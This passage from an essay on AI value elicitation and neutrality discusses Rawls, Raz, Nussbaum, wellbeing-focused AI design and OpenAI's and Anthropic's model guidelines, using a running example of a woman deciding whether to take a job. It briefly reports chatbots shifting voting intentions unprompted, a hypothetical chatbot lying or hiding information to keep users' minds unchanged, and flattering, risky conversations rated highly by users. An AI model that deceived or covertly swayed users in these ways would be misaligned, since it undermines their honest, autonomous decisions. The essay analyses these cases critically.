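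Other wishes conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Eighteen percent objected to an AI that influences people or is biased, some because they wanted to make their own decisions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale grouped influence and bias together, so we can't tell how many people cared about deciding for themselves.

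The researchers found some regional differences. Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. Answers also differed by gender, with men about 13 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness and help. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers used the same answers to simplify their list of predictors and to test it, which can make chance patterns look more reliable than they are.

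The sample is also less global than the reported 75 countries suggest. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the researchers say that only one African country and two South American countries are represented. Participants wrote only what came to mind, so they may also want values they didn't mention.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that studies of what people in different countries want from AI remain scarce. They cite one from 2025 in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean adapting to the individual student. Researchers who asked only whether accessibility mattered would have found agreement and missed this difference.

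### What an assistant can infer from someone's culture

If people in one country were more inclined than people in another to make big decisions with their families, and the country they lived in accounted for 10% of the variation between individuals, that would be a substantial cultural difference. In a 2011 comparison of surveys from up to 67 countries, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

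If the two countries are equally large and people's inclinations follow a bell curve in each, an assistant that guessed from a person's country whether she was above or below the overall average would be right about 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would get it to 50%. Suppose it then asks the woman, whose answers are right 80% of the time. If the assistant starts with a 63% probability that she wants to decide with her family, and she says she would rather decide alone, the probability that she wants to decide alone is

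(0.37 × 0.8) / (0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.2) ≈ 70%

Her one imperfect answer is therefore stronger evidence than a fairly large cultural difference, so an assistant should not ignore it just because "people from her background" decide together.

The background can still help the assistant decide what to ask. If it has learned mostly from people who make career decisions alone, it may not consider that the woman wants her mother to have a vote, and as the earlier example of her brother showed, no answer can confirm a possibility the assistant hasn't considered. Knowing that many families decide together gives it good reason to consider this one. Culture may also affect how the assistant should ask, since a blunt question about resentment could embarrass her into a polite answer.

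Hernandez and Iyengar themselves warn against assuming that people in interdependent cultures lack personal agency, or that Westerners gain nothing from acting as a group. They describe an experiment in which people familiar with both Chinese and American culture explained behaviour differently depending on which culture's symbols they had seen. Similar experiments have often failed to replicate, but it is fairly common for someone to behave like a dutiful daughter at home and an ambitious colleague at work, and the woman might write to the assistant from home or from work.

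Bao and Lam's results suggest asking about the particular people involved. If her mother thinks she should stay, the assistant could ask whether she trusts her mother to know what would suit her, and whether she would feel relieved or pressured if her mother decided for her. It could then ask what would happen if she disagreed with her mother. She might say she would gladly let her mother decide but would resent it if her brother did.

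## Can any method be neutral about the good?

An assistant that asks the woman how she would feel if her mother decided for her will accept any answer. But by asking, it assumes that her feelings about the arrangement matter, and her aunts might say that a daughter shouldn't consult her feelings at all. Whether this makes the question biased depends on whether neutrality applies to a question's assumptions or only to its answers.

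### Aims, effects and reasons

Political philosophers have long argued about whether governments should be neutral between conceptions of the good, and they distinguish three kinds of neutrality. A government has neutral aims if it doesn't set out to make one way of life more common than another. Its policies have neutral effects if they leave each way of life as easy to follow and as popular as before. It has neutral reasons if it can justify its policies without claiming that one way of life is better than another.

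An assistant can be neutral in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a health ministry pays for an assistant that encourages people to look after their parents at home, purely because care homes are expensive. The ministry's aim favours one way of life, but its reason, saving money, is neutral. Or suppose a company adds a rent calculator because users asked for one. Its aim and reason are neutral, but the effect isn't, because more daughters leave home as a result.

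Few people think neutral effects are a sensible goal. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, imagines training a chatbot until conversations with it no longer change how people intend to vote. The chatbot would treat every change of mind as a fault, and might hide information or lie to prevent one. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking to several chatbots made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Stray doesn't count this shift as proof of bias, because it could have come from good arguments or from the omission of important ones. Likewise, an assistant that had to leave the woman's intentions unchanged couldn't tell her what a carer costs if the price might change her mind.

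### What elicitation favours

The methods for finding out what people value don't name a good life, but they do suit some people better than others.

Elicitation methods tend to favour reflection over habit. In Klingefjord and colleagues' interview, GPT-4 keeps asking what lies behind a rule. Someone who gets up at three in the morning to look after her father because that is what one does may have no answer, yet she may look after him better than someone who has a good one. The stories that participants voted on were also all about people who changed, and none described someone who considered changing and was right not to.

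These methods also favour what people can put into words. When the assistant was choosing which letter to draft, asking the woman a question was worth 2.4 if her answers were right 80% of the time. If she struggles to say what she wants and is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth 0.8. An assistant that subtracts 1 for her time and effort will ask an articulate woman but not an inarticulate one. Since accepting and declining look equally good without an answer, it will have to choose the inarticulate woman's letter by tossing a coin.

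Most of the methods treat individuals as the ones whose values count. Each values card belongs to one person, who approves it alone, so a family that works out its views together can't submit one jointly. The table of utilities behind the letter had no column for her parents. Even the remedies for harm to bystanders add up the power of separate people.

Editable profiles and empowerment measures favor **revisable** commitments over binding ones. The woman can delete any line of her text profile at any time, so she can't use it to bind herself. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, binding herself to one of four lives she could reliably reach lowers her power from 2 bits to 0, however much the promise means to her. Chang's proposal is an exception because, after a person commits, the assistant changes the weights it uses.

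Designers can defend some of this without a view of the good life. Keeping a profile editable makes sense because the assistant may have misunderstood her. The assistant focuses on her because she is the one who asked, and her mother hasn't agreed to an interview. The preference for reflection is harder to defend this way, since Klingefjord and colleagues want people to reflect because they think it leads to wiser values. That is a claim about how to live, even if many people would agree with it.

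### Rawls and terms that everyone can accept

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how a society could be fair to people who disagree about the good. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or conception of the good. He thought they would want a fair share of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever they turn out to value. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are more useful for some plans than for others. A higher income helps a person who wants to live independently more than someone whose good depends on a whole community living in a certain way.

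Rawls later accepted that a free society will never agree on one philosophy, including his own. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he looked for political terms that people could accept from within their different beliefs. He called this agreement an "overlapping consensus", the idea that Taylor applied to human rights. Rawls also asked citizens and officials to settle basic political questions using "public reason", which means giving reasons that others could reasonably accept without converting to the speaker's religion or philosophy.

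Rawls didn't promise neutral effects. He thought some ways of life would lose members in any society, including a free one. His remarks on education show what he hoped for instead. He wanted children in strict religious communities to learn their constitutional rights, so that they know leaving their religion isn't a crime, but he didn't want the state to teach them that an independent life is better. He admitted that the two kinds of schooling might have similar results, but the reasons for them differ.

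An assistant that followed Rawls could tell the woman what a carer costs and what leave her employer must give her. It would avoid endorsing either the friend's philosophy that she owes it to herself to go or her aunts' philosophy that parents come first.

Rawls meant his restrictions for a society's basic institutions, so a church may teach its own view of the good life. A company could similarly sell a Catholic assistant to people who want one. The case for restraint is stronger when one assistant serves nearly everybody. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundation for society comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives this as a reason for imposing few fixed rules. Rawls's standard seems appropriate for a product that its maker describes in those terms.

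Rawls is neutral only among people who already share some moral beliefs, as he would have admitted. The terms must be acceptable to "reasonable" people, who regard one another as free and equal. Anyone who thinks a daughter should have no say in where she lives is unreasonable in this sense.

### Raz on the value of autonomy

Joseph Raz thought governments should give up on neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. He can choose when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but not much else. Raz also described a woman on a small island who spends all her time escaping from a dangerous animal. Neither lives autonomously, though both make choices all day. An autonomous person needs a variety of worthwhile options, so a government that cares about autonomy has to care which options people have.

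Raz argued that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good options. A man who cheats his neighbours doesn't make his conduct any better by choosing it freely. On this view, governments have reason to support good options but no reason to keep bad ones available for the sake of choice.

This is a form of perfectionism, the view that institutions may promote ways of living because they are better. But Raz believed there are many good lives and nobody can lead all of them. Caring for a parent and doing demanding work are both good, so his view gives the assistant no reason to steer the woman towards either city. He also opposed using criminal law against harmless vices, because punishment restricts a person's autonomy well beyond removing the one bad option. He preferred gentler measures such as subsidies.

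Raz's disagreement with Rawls would matter more if the woman said she wanted free evenings for online betting. An assistant that followed Rawls could point out that her losses would use up the savings she had said she wanted. One that followed Raz could also suggest joining a choir, on the grounds that singing is a better way to spend an evening than betting.

Jonathan Quong objects to perfectionist subsidies as a kind of paternalism. If the state makes opera cheaper because opera is good for people, it implies that they wouldn't choose well at the ordinary price. Raz's defenders can reply that some good options disappear unless somebody supports them, since a choir needs a hall and other singers. I find this reply convincing for a town council but less so for an assistant, because mentioning a choir to a user doesn't help fund its hall. It only changes what the user thinks about, and she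 may not know why the assistant brought it up.

### Is Nussbaum's list neutral?

Nussbaum sides with Rawls on this question. In a 2011 article, she argued that a state founded on Raz's ideal of autonomy shows too little respect for citizens who live by religious authority. It may tolerate them, but it officially regards their lives as lacking something important. She presents her own list of capabilities as a partial, political agreement that people can accept without sharing a view of the whole of life.

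Linda Barclay argued in 2003 that Nussbaum isn't really a political liberal, because her position relies on a fuller view of the good than political liberalism allows. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes play, emotional attachment and a relationship with the natural world, which seem to belong to a particular view of a good life. She also says that practical reason should shape how people exercise all the other capabilities. Her early defences of the list drew on Aristotle to explain what makes a life fully human.

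Nussbaum's main defence is that the list protects opportunities that nobody has to use, so it could accommodate the nun. She adds that people can support the list for their own religious or secular reasons and revise it through debate.

This answers the nun better than it answers a father who thinks that even being able to leave is bad for his daughter. Nussbaum can say that he may live by his belief but may not impose it on her, and I think she is right. But that reply relies on the claim that a daughter's say over her own life matters more than the kind of family her father values. Many people could accept that claim from within their own traditions, as Taylor's Buddhists accepted democracy. Her defence shows that such an agreement is possible, but not that people actually reach it.

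### The case for aiming at wellbeing

If complete neutrality is unavailable, a developer might as well aim at wellbeing openly. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) set out the case for this and the difficulties. Wellbeing covers much of what worries people about AI, including loneliness and misinformation, and researchers have spent decades working out how to measure it. In practice, the alternative is often a worse target. *Positive AI* mentions the complaint that social media companies optimised for attention to the detriment of their users' wellbeing and dignity. A developer who refuses to say what is good for people will still train the assistant on something, perhaps approval ratings. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the risky conversations had above-average approval ratings.

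Neglect isn't neutral either. If the woman writes at four in the morning for the third night running and asks only about train times, an assistant that never mentions sleep leaves her to cope alone with whatever is wearing her out. A human adviser who noticed the pattern would probably mention it.

Some supporters make a stronger and much more controversial claim. Van der Maden and colleagues cite Sam Harris's view that fairness and transparency matter only because they contribute to wellbeing. But the woman may want her brother to take his turn because it is fair, even if nobody ends up happier.

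There are also practical difficulties. Wellbeing changes slowly, but developers update AI systems quickly. A system that learned from weekly surveys would adjust to the woman's relief in her first month away, long before any regret appeared in the third year. van der Maden and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell which part of a system caused a change, and that goals such as autonomy and social connection can conflict on a discussion site. They suggest that designers look beyond the algorithm, for example by changing a video service's autoplay feature or starting a watch club.

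### Guidance that the user has asked for

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) tries to combine a wellbeing target with respect for different conceptions of the good. The team includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most alignment work concentrates on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. An assistant can pass every safety test and still flatter people or waste their time. They propose AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing in a "user-authored" way, with many centres of oversight rather than one.

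Critics also argue that safety work contains hidden values. A chatbot's refusal to help build a bomb is uncontroversial, but the chatbot may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, and that also reflects a moral judgement, even if nobody states it.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition" to avoid paternalism. In consented guidance, a user authorises the system to help bring her current behaviour into line with her higher goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else sets or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or seeing a doctor, whose judgement people want because it is better informed than their own, but who leaves the final decision to them. A user may also prefer an assistant that simply follows instructions.

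Suppose the woman tells the assistant in January that she wants to stop giving up every weekend, and asks it to object when she does. If she cancels a trip in February, it can remind her of what she said. It is steering her, but towards a goal she set and in a way she asked for. This is better than the assistant that maximises a score somebody else wrote.

### What flourishing looks like across countries

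Laukkonen and colleagues treat pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue as interacting parts of wellbeing, rather than choosing between theories of it. They cite the Global Flourishing Study as evidence that ideas of flourishing overlap across cultures, though the details differ.

Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson lead the study, which is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. The first results, published in 2025, came from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Participants rated their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had one of the highest averages and Japan the lowest, and some middle-income countries scored higher than richer ones on meaning and relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues report that social connection and childhood experiences mattered widely, while trade-offs between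 parts of a good life depended on context.

These results support the idea that people in very different places recognise many of the same goods. But the researchers wrote the questions, so the results aren't evidence that those people chose the list. The results also come from self-ratings, which are hard to compare between countries because people may use the answer scales differently.

The choice of weights is also still a problem, because the study's measure comes in versions with and without financial security. Suppose the woman's likely ratings in each city were as follows.

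| Part of flourishing | Stay | Take the post |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 | 7 |
| Health | 6 | 7 |
| Meaning | 8 | 8 |
| Character | 8 | 7 |
| Relationships | 9 | 6 |
| Financial security | 4 | 8 |

Staying averages 7.4 and the post 7.0 when the measure leaves out financial security. Including it reverses the order, with the post at about 7.2 and staying at about 6.8. A designer who used either version as a target would have chosen a city for her while believing that the measure applied to all cultures.

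### Does the paternalism move into the defaults?

User-authored flourishing would avoid this if the woman set the weights herself. But many people never change the default settings. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that when a large American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from about half to well over 80%, although everyone remained free to leave. If four in five users keep an assistant's original settings, the developer has decided for them how much the assistant should say about their sleep, families and ambitions.

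Every assistant needs a default for when the user hasn't chosen, so having one isn't paternalistic in itself. A developer could pick the setting that users would find easiest to predict. A default becomes paternalistic when the developer picks it to steer people towards a better life without telling them. By that test, Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal only partly avoids paternalism. They warn against hidden beliefs and nudges, and ask how users could meaningfully consent. But they also suggest choosing training data that fosters human thriving, and using filters that recognise "genuine moral depth". Developers would make these choices long before a user opened the settings menu, and the user couldn't reverse them there. Laukkonen and colleagues criticise safety work for its hidden values, and the same criticism applies to these choices.

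The assistant could ask every new user what kind of help she wants. Asking is better than setting a default without telling her, but the wording of the question may influence her answer, and new users don't know what they are agreeing to.

Consent given earlier can also conflict with what a person wants now. If the woman snaps in March that she is tired of being reminded about weekends, the assistant can follow her January request or her new one. Following the new one makes consent easy to withdraw, which is the best protection against paternalism. However, someone who asks for help with a weakness may want the assistant to persist when she wavers. The assistant could ask in January what to do if she changes her mind. I would still let her end the arrangement at any time, perhaps after one reminder that she had expected to be tempted. That isn't neutral either, because it favours revisable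 commitments over binding ones, but it makes mistakes easier to correct.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that make the best-known assistants have to settle these questions in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for neutrality that resembles Rawls's. Training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very large scale. OpenAI therefore keeps benefiting humanity as its own goal and has its models follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It also says that intelligence alone can't settle ethical trade-offs, and that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgements.

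Most of its guidance consists of defaults that users can change, which it explains partly as a way to avoid paternalism. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the model should say that only the user can decide. The woman should get a similar reply about the job.

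But OpenAI also tells its models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", with a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and truth. Instructions override these assumptions, so the assumptions mainly affect people who say little about themselves. A preference for self-actualisation would suit the friend in the new city better than Nadia, who practised patience because God asked it of her.

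Some of OpenAI's guidance on wellbeing is firmer. If someone who hasn't slept for two nights asks for flights to Iceland to "connect the final dots", the model should first encourage them to rest and talk to a professional or someone close to them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that its models may not form a relationship with a user that weakens the user's ability or wish to have relationships with other people. Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 added guidance on teenagers, who get more protection than adults.

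In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic relies less on fixed rules and more on explaining its reasons. It wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone asks for help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. Anthropic tries to avoid imposing its own picture of flourishing by appealing to what people have widely learned about being good for one another. People tend to see flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful.

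| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Maximise it within safety limits, mostly through defaults that users can change | Respect decisions within a person's own life, and usually favour them when only she is at risk |
| Wellbeing | Specific guidance on distress, and a fixed rule protecting human relationships | A general concern for long-term flourishing |
| Contested values | Objectivity by default, which a user can change only by an explicit instruction | Balanced information, and by default no volunteered opinions on divisive political questions |

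Respect for autonomy and concern for wellbeing conflict in both documents. Suppose the woman writes to the assistant every evening after her father is asleep. She says she has stopped answering her friends because the assistant is easier to talk to, and that she is happy with this. Under OpenAI's fixed rule, the model must not encourage this, whatever she says. One can defend the rule without a theory of the good life, because a company that profits from lonely users shouldn't be free to make them lonelier. But the rule also applies to a woman who has thought carefully about it and prefers a solitary life with a chatbot.

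Anthropic says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection, and that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about her having other support. This leaves more room for her own view, but it also brings back Carlsmith's problem, because Claude has to judge what she would endorse and what counts as reflecting well. OpenAI makes the value judgement in advance, where the public can read it and object. Anthropic leaves more of it to Claude, which can take account of her circumstances during the conversation, but outsiders can't easily check what Claude decided. I think there is a good case for setting in advance the few rules that protect users from the company itself, and leaving the rest to the person concerned.

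### Would each side call the answer fair?

Stray, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes a way to test neutrality on contested public questions. He doesn't think telling an AI to be objective is enough, because it can state only true facts and still mislead people by leaving others out. He would follow Wikipedia's policy on neutral articles and ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of each side approves and that percentage is as high as possible.

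Suppose the question is whether adult children owe their parents care, and surveys give these results.

| Answer | Approval among those who say yes | Approval among those who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a duty | 85% | 10% |
| Gives a short list of points for each side | 45% | 45% |
| Explains each side at length | 60% | 52% |

Requiring strictly equal approval favours the short list. But both sides think the long answer represents them better, so rejecting it because its approval is slightly uneven seems perverse. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach together, which I think is the better version. By that standard, the long answer wins with 52%.

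It gives small groups a lot of power, though. If only 5% of a small third side approve of any answer, no answer can score above 5%. Stray would include only significant positions, which many people hold or which have consequences for many people, but somebody has to decide which positions are significant. He admits this is difficult, and gives the flat earth as an example of a view that would be tiresome to keep answering.

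The proposal doesn't require neutral effects, since people may change their minds after reading a fair answer. Stray bases it on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, without assuming that the views are equally good. That is a moral reason, but people with very different conceptions of the good could share it. So far he has illustrated the idea with three answers about the war in Gaza from a small language model, and hasn't surveyed anyone about them. He also expects approval on the most bitter questions to be low, perhaps 20% from each side, because people tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them.

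The woman hasn't asked for a fair summary of a public debate, and an assistant that weighed her family's opinions equally with her own would be treating her decision as a vote. But she may well ask it why her brother never helps. It has heard only her side, so it could easily write an explanation he wouldn't recognise. If she is willing to show him the explanation, Stray's question would be a good one to ask him.
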